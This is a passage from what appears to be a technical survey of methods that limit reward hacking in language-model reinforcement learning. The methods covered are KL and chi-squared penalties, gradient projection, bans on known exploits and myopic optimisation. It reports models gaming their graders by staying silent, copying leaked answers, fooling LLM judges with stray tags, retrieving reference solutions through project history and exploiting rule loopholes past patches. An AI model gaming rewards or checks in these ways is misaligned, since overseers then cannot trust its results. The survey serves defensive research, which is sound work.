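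The agents learned to say nothing. The student then tended to say nothing too, and the classifier gave an empty reply a neutral score of 0.5. Agents with 20 nats also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more rewards into each conversation. They used most of their budget in the first few turns. After that, the untrained model itself tended to continue the silence, so staying silent used little more of the budget. GPT-3.5 Turbo compared pairs of transcripts and judged the untrained model's teaching better than the 10-nat agents' 84.7 percent of the time and better than the 20-nat agents' 88.7 percent of the time.

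With the same total budget of 10 nats, longer conversations produced silence at least as often as 256-token ones, even though the average budget per token fell from about 0.04 nats. A low per-token average can therefore make a budget look stricter than it is, so Cohen and colleagues recommend that developers track the total KL divergence over a whole episode. They acknowledge that the experiment did not test the claim that near-optimal policies are simple. Silence is a simple policy, but its simplicity does not come from maximising this particular reward.

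Cohen and colleagues propose using a more pessimistic imitator as the reference model. It considers a set of plausible explanations of the human's behaviour and assigns each action the lowest probability it has under any of them. When the explanations disagree, these probabilities add up to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks a person for help. If the set includes the true explanation, any policy within a given KL budget of this imitator is also within that budget of the human. In theory, the imitator needs less help over time, but nobody knows how to build one efficiently. Cohen and colleagues suggest a group of models as a possible approximation, though they hesitate to endorse this where a catastrophe is possible.

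### Penalising large changes more heavily

A quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor investigated in 2016, directly limits how much more likely any response can become. It ranks the reference model's possible responses by proxy reward and picks at random from the top fraction. If that fraction is 1 percent, no response can become more than 100 times as likely as it was under the reference model, so an exploit that starts at 0.09 percent can reach at most 9 percent. This quantilizer is 4.6 nats from the reference model, and an ordinary KL limit of that size would let the same exploit reach about 74 percent. The protection weakens as the fraction shrinks. Kwa and colleagues study a similar method that accepts any response above a threshold. They show that when the error is sufficiently heavy-tailed, raising the threshold brings the true reward back to the reference model's average.

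Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, propose a penalty that can be used in training and discourages large increases more strongly than KL does. They start from the idea that designers choose a proxy because it works for ordinary behaviour. They call a proxy r-correlated if its correlation with the true reward is r, a number above zero, across the states and actions that the reference policy visits. Elsewhere, the two rewards can differ by any amount. They define reward hacking as optimising such a proxy in a way that leaves the true reward lower than the reference policy's.

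One example is a traffic simulation with a few self-driving cars. When people drive normally, average speed is a good proxy for journey time. Cars trained on speed alone learned to block the motorway's on-ramps, which kept traffic on the motorway fast but left other drivers waiting indefinitely. Human drivers almost never do this, so the correlation between speed and journey time in normal driving doesn't extend to it.

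Their penalty uses the chi-squared divergence (χ²). For each state and action, divide how often the new policy visits it by how often the reference policy does, and subtract one. The divergence is the average of this number over the new policy's visits. They prove that

gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) × (gain in proxy reward − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

where each gain is relative to the reference policy and measured in standard deviations of that reward under the reference policy. If r is 0.8, the proxy gain is 1 and χ² is 1.25, the true reward must rise by at least 0.41 standard deviations. If χ² is 4, the bound is −0.25, so the result may be worse than the reference policy. The guarantee also requires that the new policy never does anything the reference policy never does.

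The chi-squared divergence grows with the ratio of a behaviour's new rate to its old rate, while KL grows only with the logarithm of that ratio. If training raises a behaviour's rate from p to q and changes nothing else, χ² is (q − p)² / (p(1 − p)). The table uses this formula to compare two limits that leave equal room for honest improvement.

| Behaviour | Starting rate | Highest rate with KL at 1 nat | Highest rate with χ² at 2.7 |
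|---|---|---|---|
| Rare exploit | 0.09% | 22% | 5% |
| Common exploit | 10% | 69% | 59% |
| Honest solution | 20% | 86% | 86% |

The chi-squared limit is much better at restraining the rare exploit but only slightly better with the common one.

Laidlaw and colleagues also argue for comparing the states the policies reach as well as the actions they choose. In their simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step had similar action probabilities to the reference policy but led to dangerous glucose levels. The two comparisons are equivalent for a chatbot that answers a single message, but they can give different results when a model acts over many steps.

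They tested the method in five environments and trained a second network to estimate how the visits differed. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, and higher is better.

| Environment | Reference policy | No penalty | KL on actions | χ² on states and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic response | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
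| Glucose control (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |
| Tomato-watering gridworld | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

Training without a penalty was disastrous in every environment, and both penalties prevented the worst outcomes. The new penalty's advantage was large for glucose control and the gridworld but small for the chatbot, the only language-model test. The results use the coefficient that gave each method the highest true reward. A developer who can't measure the true reward would have to choose the coefficient some other way.

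Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, consider the guarantee too weak. They train against the worst true reward that is consistent with the assumed correlation, which gives a tighter bound:

gain in true reward ≥ r × proxy gain − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − proxy gain²)

With the same r of 0.8, proxy gain of 1 and χ² of 1.25, this guarantees that the true reward rises by at least 0.5 standard deviations instead of 0.41. The method also had better worst-case results than the original in the paper's experiments. Both guarantees depend on knowing r, which a developer can estimate only by measuring the true reward on a sample of the reference policy's behaviour.

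### When the best policy is too far away

Any penalty on distance from the reference policy assumes that hacks are far enough beyond good solutions for the penalty to outweigh their extra reward. Suppose the reference policy earns a reward of 0, the best honest policy earns 5 at a distance of 2, and a hack earns 10 at a distance of 3. The honest policy beats the reference policy only if the penalty coefficient is below 2.5, and beats the hack only if it is above 5. A weak penalty therefore favours the hack, a strong one favours the reference policy, and no coefficient makes the honest policy the best of the three.

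Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, checked how often this happens in four small gridworlds. They trained a safe policy, a hacking policy and a policy that learned from the true reward, then looked for any coefficient that would rank the third policy highest. They did this for KL and the square root of χ², with two ways of adding randomness to the policies and ten training runs per combination. In 9 of the 16 combinations, no run had a suitable coefficient. All ten runs had one in only two combinations, both in the same gridworld.

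This is good evidence that even a perfectly tuned distance penalty can block the best policy. The penalty could still be useful in these gridworlds, because the comparison included only three policies, and training with the penalty might find a fourth that improves on the safe policy without hacking.

### Choosing the measure and its strength

In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) note that the teams behind the open models GLM-4.5 and Olmo dropped the KL penalty for tasks with rule-based rewards, since it slows training and may not improve the results. Ackermann and colleagues warn that dropping it when training with a reward model or an LLM judge risks reward hacking.

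For tasks with a single response, total KL per response is a reasonable default, and χ² is worth trying when the main concern is rare exploits. For agents that act over many steps, limiting the states they visit has worked better in simulated environments. This is harder because the developer has to estimate how often each policy reaches each state, and Liu and colleagues found that the protection depends heavily on the accuracy of those estimates. Whatever measure they use, developers should also track it separately for each type of task, since an average can hide a large change on a few prompts.

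When the proxy is a reward model, the amount of data it was trained on gives some guidance on how large the KL budget should be. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives a limit on the true reward that a policy can gain from a reward model trained on M comparisons between responses. The possible gain grows with the square root of the KL budget or of log M, whichever is smaller. The budget should therefore grow roughly in line with log M. A larger budget risks overoptimisation, and a smaller one leaves some of what the reward model has learned unused.

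Much more data therefore justifies only a slightly looser limit. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 adds about 6 nats to the logarithm. Aouad and colleagues found that the predicted curve fitted the best true reward well over this range, although in some settings a curve proportional to log M fitted about equally well. They selected or reweighted responses from a fixed model rather than training a new policy. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL than selection for the same improvement, so developers shouldn't copy a budget in nats from one method to the other.

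The training record alone can't show whether the chosen penalty strength is right. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove this in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* for graders that accept every correct answer and some wrong ones. Swapping which accepted answers are correct and which are wrong would leave the rewards, gradients and KL values unchanged, so no penalty based only on that record can guarantee fewer hacks without risking the loss of correct answers. Developers therefore need to independently check some accepted answers for correctness.

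With such checks, a developer can train with the limit set at several strengths and plot the proxy reward and the audited score against distance from the reference model. The limit is too loose if the proxy reward keeps rising after the audited score has peaked, or if hacks make up a larger share of accepted responses than they did for the reference model. Even before the audited score falls, extra checks are justified if the model uses most of its KL budget on the first few tokens and then settles into a simple routine, as the silent teachers did, or if a handful of extreme scores drives up the average reward.

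The limit is too tight if both scores stay close to the reference model's and loosening it raises both. If loosening it increases hacking before it brings any real improvement, adjusting the coefficient is unlikely to help. The developer then needs a different measure of distance, a better reference model or another kind of constraint.

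## Limiting the weight updates that training may make

Distance from a reference model does not always distinguish reward hacking from genuine learning. Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, trained one model on maths problems with leaked answers and another on problems without the leak. The first model learned to copy the answers, but its KL divergence from the starting model rose similarly to the second model's. Training can instead limit changes to the weights, in the hope that hacks and genuine improvements need different changes.

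### The main directions of an update

A language model contains hundreds of weight matrices, each of which turns a list of input numbers into a list of output numbers. Subtracting a matrix's values before reinforcement learning from its current values gives its update. Suppose a tiny layer has two inputs and two outputs, and training has changed its weights by these amounts:

| | First input | Second input |
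|---|---|---|
| First output | 3 | 1 |
| Second output | 4 | −0.75 |

An input of (1, 0) now changes the layer's output by (3, 4), which has length 5. An input of (0, 1) changes it by (1, −0.75), which has length 1.25 and is at right angles to the first change.

Singular value decomposition (SVD) splits any matrix into parts like these. Each part has an input direction, which determines what triggers the change, an output direction, which determines what the change does, and a singular value, which measures the part's strength. In the example, the output directions are (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6), with singular values of 5 and 1.25. Keeping only the stronger part, called the update's rank-1 part, leaves the column (3, 4) and turns the other column into zeros.

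The rank-1 part of the update seems to account for most of what a model learns about reasoning from reinforcement learning. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) measured its contribution by scaling it up to the size of the full update and adding it to the original model. Ye, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR*, discarded the rest of the update every ten steps while training models on arithmetic puzzles. The training reward stayed well below that of ordinary GRPO, but accuracy on test problems was only slightly lower. Much of GRPO's extra training reward apparently came from changes that did little to improve test accuracy.

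The discarded parts of the updates were still useful. When Ye and colleagues kept only the rank-1 part of the updates to five finished models, four of the models scored about 4 points lower on a safety benchmark. The fifth, which had also gone through supervised fine-tuning, scored higher.

### Keeping only trusted directions

*Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, by Wenlong Deng and colleagues, first compares clean and hacking runs. The team measured how closely the main output direction at step 20 matched the one at step 80, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. The average was around 0.8 in the clean run and about 0.2 lower in the hacking run, where some layers fell below 0.1. The team concluded that hacking arises when updates drift from a stable path, and designed a method to keep them on it.

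The method begins with a few steps of supervised training on clean data. For each weight matrix, SVD of the resulting update gives the K strongest output directions, u₁ to u_K. During reinforcement learning, the method replaces each gradient G, the raw signal for how to change the weights, with

α₁u₁(u₁ᵀG) + … + α_K u_K(u_KᵀG)

Each term is the part of the gradient along one trusted direction, multiplied by a weight α. The weight is that direction's singular value divided by the sum of all K singular values. The method discards the rest of the gradient, whereas gradient routing sends updates from detected hacks into parameters that developers can later remove.

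Suppose the update in the table came from clean training, and the gradient for the first input is now (2, 1), which is 2 units along (0.6, 0.8) plus 1 unit along (0.8, −0.6). With K = 1, the method keeps only the first component, (1.2, 1.6). With K = 2, it multiplies the two components by 0.8 and 0.2, and their sum is (1.12, 1.16).

Wenlong Deng's team tested the method on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with 24,379 maths problems and the loophole from *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, which disguises the correct answer as a problem ID in the prompt. They measured the true reward with an evaluation that lacked the loophole. Every run also had a weak KL penalty of 0.001 per nat.

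| Method | Peak true reward | After one pass through the data | After two passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 0.505 | 0.190 | 0.000 |
| Projection, rank 1 | 0.522 | 0.516 | 0.514 |
| Projection, rank 5 | 0.530 | 0.518 | 0.529 |
| Projection, rank 10 | 0.541 | 0.532 | 0.510 |

Plain training reached a proxy reward of nearly 0.9 within about 50 steps. By the end of the second pass, the model could no longer solve the problems without the leaked answers. The rank-1 run did not reach the hacking regime within 400 steps, but the rank-5 and rank-10 runs reached it at about step 200.

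The paper's batch settings imply about 256 problems per step, so the second pass ends at about step 190. The good scores for ranks 5 and 10 in the last column therefore come from just before those runs began to hack. A developer who had stopped plain training at its peak would also have had a model nearly as good as the projected ones, but finding the peak requires a measure of the true reward.

### How a hack can fit inside the trusted directions

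If the updates in the rank-5 and rank-10 runs stayed within the trusted directions, the late hacking means that those directions allowed the exploit from the start. The clean warm-up had identified directions that were useful for maths, but it had not ruled out that they could also be used for cheating.

The method's design suggests one reason, though the paper does not test it. The projection restricts the output directions but leaves the input directions free, so training can attach a trusted change to a new trigger. In this loophole, an honest solution and a copied one end with the same number and differ mainly in where the model got it. An update that makes the model more ready to commit to an answer could therefore support either solving or copying, depending on whether a finished calculation or a problem ID triggers it.

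A rank-1 limit also allows much more change than the name suggests. The model has 252 of the matrices that are usually trained, each with at least 2,048 inputs, so a rank-1 limit on all of them would still let training adjust more than half a million numbers. Reinforcement learning can improve a model substantially by adjusting far fewer. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained the same model by adjusting only the strengths of a few fixed random matrices. With 16 adjustable numbers, its score on a set of competition maths problems rose from 55 to 64 percent. With 504 it reached 66.6 percent, compared with 69 percent when training could change every weight.

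*Structure Over Scale* (2026) likewise found that the results of GRPO on hard maths were broadly stable across low-rank updates. A low-rank update can still be harmful. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) describes earlier work in which a single rank-1 adapter, a small set of added weights, was enough to make a model broadly misaligned. Any protection must therefore depend on which directions the warm-up selects, not just on how few there are.

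The late hacks may also have happened because the updates moved outside the trusted directions. Adam, the most widely used optimiser, rescales the gradient separately for each weight, so every weight moves by about the learning rate at each step, as *How Low Can You Go* (2026) notes. In the tiny layer, Adam's first step would turn the projected gradient (1.2, 1.6) into equal moves on both outputs, so the update would no longer point along (0.6, 0.8). The paper does not name its optimiser. A developer who uses Adam should project the final update as well as the gradient.

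### Blocked directions or slower learning

The projected runs hacked later, but the experiment doesn't show that the choice of directions was the cause, because projection also makes the gradient smaller. In the tiny layer with K at 2, the trusted directions cover every possible output, so the method blocks nothing, but the weights still shrink the gradient from a length of 2.24 to 1.61. With ten equally strong directions, each component would shrink to a tenth of its size.

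Under plain gradient descent, a smaller gradient means slower learning, which can by itself delay a hack. Junwei Deng and colleagues tested *SimHack* with eight recipes, and the only recipe in which hacking apparently never became dominant had less than half the learning rate of the other seven. In the toy multiplication task of Li and colleagues, the grader accepted the same wrong answer on every problem. Training with Adam raised that answer's share of accepted responses by 3 percentage points on average, and by 60 points at three times the learning rate.

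Some of the evidence favours the trusted directions over slower learning as the explanation. A rank-1 projection gives its only direction a weight of 1, so under plain gradient descent it would take larger steps than ranks 5 and 10 if the gradient is strongest along that direction. Yet the rank-1 run was the slowest to hack, so shrinkage from the weights doesn't easily explain the order of the three runs. With Adam, most of that shrinkage would cancel out. The projected models also scored higher after one pass than plain training did at its peak, so the method slowed honest learning less than it slowed the hack. Slower learning could still explain part of the gap between the projected runs and plain training.

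Two comparisons missing from the paper would separate the explanations. One would project updates onto random directions with the same weights. If that delayed hacking for just as long, the clean warm-up would not be contributing to the delay. The other would run plain training with the learning rate lowered until its updates matched the projected ones in size. Morris and colleagues had a similar problem comparing updates of different sizes, and tried seven learning rates at each size.

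The rank-1 projection also needs to be tested beyond step 400. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) doubled the length of some runs to check whether slow learning explained their low hacking rates, and found that the rates hardly changed. Wenlong Deng's team, which describes its work on the projection as a preliminary study, does not report how much results vary between runs, so the experiments also need to be repeated with different random seeds. For now, trusted-direction projection is a promising way to delay a known kind of hack, but there is little basis for relying on it to prevent one.

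### Avoiding sharp peaks in the reward

Gradient regularisation needs no clean warm-up. Ackermann and colleagues propose that hacks often sit on sharp peaks of the proxy reward, where a small change to the weights causes a large loss of reward. Training then maximises

average proxy reward − γ × (length of the gradient)²

where γ sets the strength of the penalty. A steep slope costs more than a gentle one. If one peak curves ten times as sharply as another, its slope at the same small distance from the top is ten times as steep and the penalty is a hundred times as large. Sampling noise keeps moving a model around near a peak, so the penalty favours broad ones.

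The argument that broad peaks are safer depends on the true reward changing gradually. If two very similar responses receive very different proxy rewards but must have similar true rewards, the proxy is wrong about at least one of them. Ackermann and colleagues prove a version of this for policies that choose from a continuous range of actions. They acknowledge that the result does not transfer directly to text, where changing one digit can make a correct answer wrong.

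Their experiments are more persuasive than the theory. They trained two small Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems, with either a rule-based grader or an LLM judge. The table gives the percentage of test problems solved.

| Method | Rules, 0.5B model | Rules, 1.5B model | Judge, 0.5B model | Judge, 1.5B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0 | 37.5 | 3.0 | 37.5 |
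| No penalty | 52.1 | 72.9 | 20.7 | 1.9 |
| KL penalty | 44.2 | 72.4 | 24.2 | 55.5 |
| Gradient regularisation | 56.2 | 75.7 | 41.0 | 67.8 |

The judge had access to the correct answers, but without a penalty the models learned to fool it with extra brackets and invented HTML tags. The gradient grew larger when this hacking began, as the sharp-peak hypothesis predicts. The penalty increased the time needed to update the weights from 60 to 150 milliseconds, a small increase compared with the 7.4 seconds spent generating the responses.

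A second result links flatter regions to better rewards. In a summarisation task, Ackermann and colleagues periodically replaced the KL penalty's reference model with the current model, which let the model move further from its starting point. With a 1-billion-parameter model, this raised the share of summaries judged better than a human's from 62.2 to 78.1 percent. Weakening the KL penalty instead also allows more movement, but did not work as well at any setting tested. The gradient shrank late in each interval between resets, and the reward model became more accurate on the policy's responses.

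However, gradient regularisation failed in Wenlong Deng's experiment with leaked answers. The true reward was 0.39 after one pass through the data, higher than the 0.19 from plain training, but it fell to zero by the end of the second pass. With sharpness-aware minimisation, a related method that computes each update from a nearby point where the objective is worse, the true reward fell from 0.44 to zero.

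The difference may come from the exploits. Copying a number from the prompt works on every problem and requires no delicate reasoning, so it could still earn reward after small changes to the weights. The hack would then occupy a broad peak, and a preference for broad peaks would not remove it. Ackermann and colleagues warn of this case and add that monitoring the gradient could then be misleading. This explanation is still a guess, because Wenlong Deng's team did not measure how sharp the peak was. Poor tuning could also explain the difference. Deng's team did not report the strength of the penalty, whereas Ackermann and colleagues searched for the best strength for each model size when they trained with reward models.

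### When problems share an update

Because problems share weights, training on one can help or hurt an exploit on another. Li and colleagues work out which to expect. Suppose the grader gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and the average pass rate is V. Relative to that average, an accepted response scores 1 − V and a rejected one scores −V. If a share u of the problems accept a certain wrong answer, and the model is equally likely to give it on all of them, the average push on that answer is

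u(1 − V) − (1 − u)V = u − V

Training therefore tends to encourage the wrong answer when the share of problems that accept it exceeds the pass rate. If 16 of 64 problems accept it, the share u is 0.25, so training encourages the wrong answer early on, when the pass rate is 20 percent, and discourages it once the pass rate reaches 60 percent. In practice the share must be weighted by how often the model makes the mistake on each problem and by how much the problems' gradients overlap. The formula also covers only one of the ways problems affect each other, and Li and colleagues found that the others were about as large.

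To check that sharing the model was responsible, they gave each problem its own copy. The number of problems that accepted a given wrong answer then made almost no difference. Even when every problem accepted the same wrong answer, the copies solved 95.9 percent of the problems correctly.

The finding helps developers decide which grader errors to fix first. Li and colleagues compared two repairs that removed the same number of accepted errors. One removed a wrong answer that the grader accepted on every problem, and the other removed wrong answers that it accepted on only one problem each. The first repair led to higher accuracy than the second, by 8 points at one learning rate and 38 points at a larger one. The grader's own score was at least 0.973 in every case, so developers could not have seen the difference from that score.

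The same reasoning may explain why it was so hard to stop the model from copying the leaked answers. Every problem came with a usable ID, so training never penalised copying it. Wang, Joshi and colleagues found that adding problems without the leak did not prevent hacking, because the model learned to copy whenever an answer was there. Adding problems with a wrong ID should work better, since copying would fail on them and the resulting updates would discourage it. Projection might strengthen this effect by forcing the updates from all the problems into the same few directions, but it would equally reinforce an exploit that most problems reward. None of these experiments tested either prediction on a language model.

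### Forecasting an update before accepting it

Opryshko and colleagues propose Modification-Considering Value Learning, which evaluates an update's consequences before accepting it. The method works with agents that store their experiences and learn from them repeatedly. When a new experience arrives, the method makes two copies of the agent and trains both for the same number of steps, one with the new experience and one without it. It then scores the two policies using the agent's current estimates of reward, held fixed during the comparison. If the policy trained with the new experience scores lower, the agent discards that experience.

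In one test, an agent earns reward by moving a box upwards. It first trains in a safe version of the task, then enters a version with a cell that gives 5 points whenever the agent steps on it. The agent would score highest by repeatedly stepping on that cell and pushing the box down. An agent that learned from the bonus would do this, but the current estimates come from the safe version, which has no bonus, so they give a future spent this way a low score.

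Opryshko and colleagues prove that if the estimated return of each forecast policy is within ε of its true return, the rule rejects any experience that would lower the true return by more than 2ε. The guarantee applies to one decision at a time, so small losses could add up over many accepted experiences.

Across four gridworlds and three simulated robots, the method performed about as well as agents trained on the true reward, while ordinary agents hacked. The forecast has to extend far enough ahead. Comparing the agent before and after a single update did not reliably prevent hacking, because by the time one update changed the agent's behaviour, its estimates already favoured the hack. Discarding a suspect experience also worked better than replacing its reward with a punishment, because punished agents avoided the hack in the forecasts too, which made further hacking experiences harder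 to recognise.

A simpler defence, in which agents kept using the reward estimates from their clean training and made no forecasts, did nearly as well in many cases. These agents matched the true-reward agents in five of the seven tasks. Forecasting helped most where the estimates contained errors. On the simulated robots, forecasting made training take 1.8 to 4.2 times as long, even though the method ran a forecast only when a reward differed noticeably from its estimate. The experiments did not include language models, where each forecast would require training two copies of the model and sampling new responses from both.

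The method also depends on clean experience at the start. Without any, an agent trained with it hacked as much as an ordinary agent, although 300 steps of safe training were enough in the box task. Even a long clean period cannot help if the reward already favours the wrong behaviour during it. In Opryshko and colleagues' example of the boat race, an agent that has learned to value the targets along the course would not rate a future spent circling them as bad.

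## Banning known exploits and shortening the planning horizon

Limits on distance and on weight updates don't require anyone to identify a particular exploit. A developer who already knows of one can ban it. The ban can be a hard rule, which blocks an action or gives zero reward to any response that uses it, or a ceiling on how much the model hacks on average.

### A rule and a ceiling

In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) use a ceiling to repair a chat model that has already learned to hack its reward model. They first train a network to tell this model's responses from those it gave before reinforcement learning, and treat the network's score as a reconstruction of the reward the model learned to pursue. They then split the score into contributions from many features, such as padding or needless caveats. Features that contribute far more than usual on known hacks make up the hacking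 score, and the rest make up the clean reward.

Training maximises the average clean reward on condition that the average hacking score stays at or below a ceiling ε, typically 10 to 20 percent of its original value. To enforce this, the method subtracts λ times the hacking score from the reward and keeps adjusting λ:

λ ← max(0, λ + α × (average hacking score − ε))

where α sets the size of the adjustments. Suppose the average hacking score is 1, the ceiling is 0.15 and α is 0.5. The first adjustment raises λ from 0 to 0.425, so each point of hacking score now costs 0.425 points of reward. The multiplier keeps rising until the average falls below the ceiling, and then it shrinks.

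The paper calls this a "hard constraint", but it permits some hacking. If every hacked response scores 1 and every other response scores 0, a model under this ceiling can still hack in 15 percent of its responses, and those hacks could all be on one type of task.

Beigi and colleagues compared the ceiling with a fixed penalty on the same hacking score and with an ordinary KL penalty. The first two columns of results come from a test where the true reward was known, and the third comes from a model that had become too cautious.

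| Method | True reward | Proxy minus true reward | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.52 | 1.86 | 23.4% |
| KL penalty | 3.78 | 1.42 | 18.2% |
| Fixed penalty on hacking score | 4.38 | 0.41 | 8.2% |
| Ceiling on hacking score | 4.35 | 0.45 | 8.8% |

The ceiling did about as well as the fixed penalty. It removes the need to tune the penalty's strength, although someone still has to choose the ceiling.

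Both methods cover only the features they measure. They need roughly 100 to 500 examples of known hacks, and Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that this limits the methods' use against hacks nobody has anticipated. If the diagnosis misses a feature, that feature stays in the clean reward, and training keeps rewarding it.

### Closing off routes in coding tasks

Developers of coding agents mostly use hard rules. One example is the network rule in *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report*, which also tells the agent what it may not do. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026) describes agents that obtained the reference solution by four routes, including the project's history and the package installer. Its developers hid the history and blocked every outgoing connection except those to approved services, rather than listing banned commands. The block also stops download methods that nobody has thought of, as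 long as the approved services don't hold the answers.

Careful preparation still misses exploits. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes using an agent to look for hacks in the training environments, tightening the restrictions in response, and then running the agent again. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports that its environments were audited before training began but still needed 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories during the run. The problems included broken tasks as well as leaked answers. The right list of bans may also depend on the model. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* reports that four models trained in the same kind of coding environment did not all settle on the same main exploit.

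Repairing checkers has worked much better in some domains than in others. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) alternates between a model that attacks a task's checker and one that repairs it. On KernelBench, where models write fast code for graphics processors, this method cut the success rate of publicly reported exploits from 62 percent to zero. On the more varied command-line tasks of Terminal Bench, it cut the success rate of known exploits only from 50 to 39 percent. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) found several different exploits within the same tasks and recommends a new search after every repair.

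Tighter restrictions can reduce hacking without making tasks harder. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), measures such as better-protected graders and restricted file access reduced hacking from 6.5 to 0.8 percent, while task success barely changed (83.2 percent before and 82.8 percent after). But the models tested were not learning from the restricted tasks. Reinforcement learning would keep rewarding any exploit that remained, so the same measures could work less well in training.

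### Seventy-two simulated rulebooks

*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* tests what happens when each new exploit leads to a new ban. The researchers built 72 simulated rule systems. They based 32 on real regulations with documented loopholes and left out the amendments that later closed them. The other 40 contain planted loopholes, half of them in realistic institutions and half in fictional worlds.

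The model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, reads the rules, the scoring system and the current patches, which ban exploits found in earlier rounds. It then writes a plan for getting a high score. Nobody tells it to look for loopholes. A second language model, Gemini 3 Flash, identifies the plan's actions, works out their results and calculates the score. A plan that breaks a patch gets zero reward. Any other plan earns up to 1 point for its rank among the plans from the same round, plus 1 point if it beats the best score so far or half a point if it doesn't. After each round, the system writes a patch for every successful exploit and adds it to the prompt.

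In ten rounds of six plans each, the trained model found loopholes matching 61 percent of the real amendments. The same model without training found 43 percent when it received a growing list of patches, and 54 percent when it wrote all 60 plans at once with no new patches. In the realistic institutions, the trained model found 52 percent of the planted loopholes, while the untrained model found 46 percent with a growing list of patches and 44 percent when it wrote all its plans at once. In the fictional worlds, the trained model found 52 percent of the planted loopholes, but the untrained model found 61 percent when it wrote all its plans at once.

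Other constraints made little difference. Multiplying the penalties in the scoring system by as much as 20 delayed the first loophole but barely changed how many the model found. In three of the real regulations, the model matched 70 percent of the amendments without a KL penalty and between 67 and 73 percent with penalties from 0.001 to 0.5. This may be because the untrained model could already propose about half of the loopholes, and KL limits are much weaker against common exploits than against rare ones. Making sampling less random helped most, but the model still matched 57 percent of the amendments.

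The researchers then extended training from 10 rounds to 100 in five of the real regulations.

| Regulation | Loopholes found | Patches at the end | Round with the best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline tickets | 65 | 54 | 0 |
| Pharmaceutical patents | 64 | 58 | 12 |
| US government procurement | 46 | 42 | 50 |
| Credit cards | 32 | 32 | 1 |
| NBA salary cap | 12 | 12 | 36 |

The model kept finding loopholes throughout the 100 rounds, although no run improved on its best score after round 50. One reason is that the reward depends partly on rank. The best compliant plan in a weak group still earns a high reward, so training keeps favouring loopholes the patches don't yet cover. GRPO also compares responses within a group, so the same thing could happen in ordinary training.

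The patches did have an effect. In the last round, no plans passed under four of the regulations, and 17 percent passed under the fifth. Compliant plans may have become hard to find by then, but one round is too small a sample to show that the model had run out of loopholes.

### Patching the wording or repairing the reward

In the patent and credit card runs, some of the later plans kept an earlier exploit's mechanism and changed only enough to satisfy the wording of the patches. The researchers blame patches that blocked an exploit's visible form but not its mechanism, a case of the nearest unblocked strategy problem that Yudkowsky described.

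The patent run shows how long such a sequence can become. When a US drug company sues a generic rival over a patent, the regulator normally has to wait 30 months before approving the rival's product. The first patch stopped companies from stacking these delays, as Congress did in 2003. The next patches limited payments to rivals for staying off the market, a practice that the Supreme Court opened to antitrust challenges in 2013. Later patches dealt with minor reformulations and repeated lawsuits, which Congress had not restricted by 2026. Each patch closed one way of delaying competition, but none changed the scoring system.

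In coding, a rule against editing a particular test file forbids only that exploit, and the model may still be able to interfere with the tests in some other way. Grading the code in a separate environment, as the developers of the Beam model did, fixes the reward itself, because tampering with the tests no longer increases it. This doesn't stop a model from special-casing the visible tests, so developers also need tests the model hasn't seen.

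Asking the model to identify its own exploits is unlikely to be enough. When the researchers asked it to review the loopholes it had found, it flagged only 37 percent as exploitative.

Training on a simulated rulebook differs from ordinary training in several ways. The model wrote plans but never carried them out. Each regulation had its own training run, whereas an ordinary run trains one set of weights on thousands of tasks. Language models also simulated the consequences, wrote the patches and decided which loopholes matched the real amendments. Human annotators supported some of these judgments, accepting 90 percent of the simulator's readings of the plans and agreeing with the matching judge on 93 of 100 pairs.

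The model might have learned to exploit the simulator rather than the rules. The researchers tested this by asking the model which of two plans would score higher, and it was right only 54 percent of the time. This is weak evidence against that possibility, because a model can learn to exploit a grader without being able to predict its scores. The researchers present the results as evidence for a mechanism and warn against concluding that no defence can work. The experiment is good evidence that written bans can fail to stop reward hacking when the rules are complex and the reward stays the same. It doesn't show how many rounds of patching a coding environment would need, and the KernelBench result suggests that repairs sometimes succeed.

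### Rewarding one step at a time

Bans depend on someone recognising the exploit. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) proposes a method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, for preventing multi-step hacks without having to recognise them. Such hacks matter more as tasks get longer. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, hacking was rare in chains of one or two steps and rose sharply at five.

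Ordinary reinforcement learning credits each action with its immediate reward and all the rewards that follow. MONA removes the later rewards and replaces them with an overseer's opinion. In each state s, it trains the model to choose the action a that maximises

immediate reward(s, a) + approval(s, a)

The approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help with the rest of the task. The overseer has to make this estimate without seeing the action's results.

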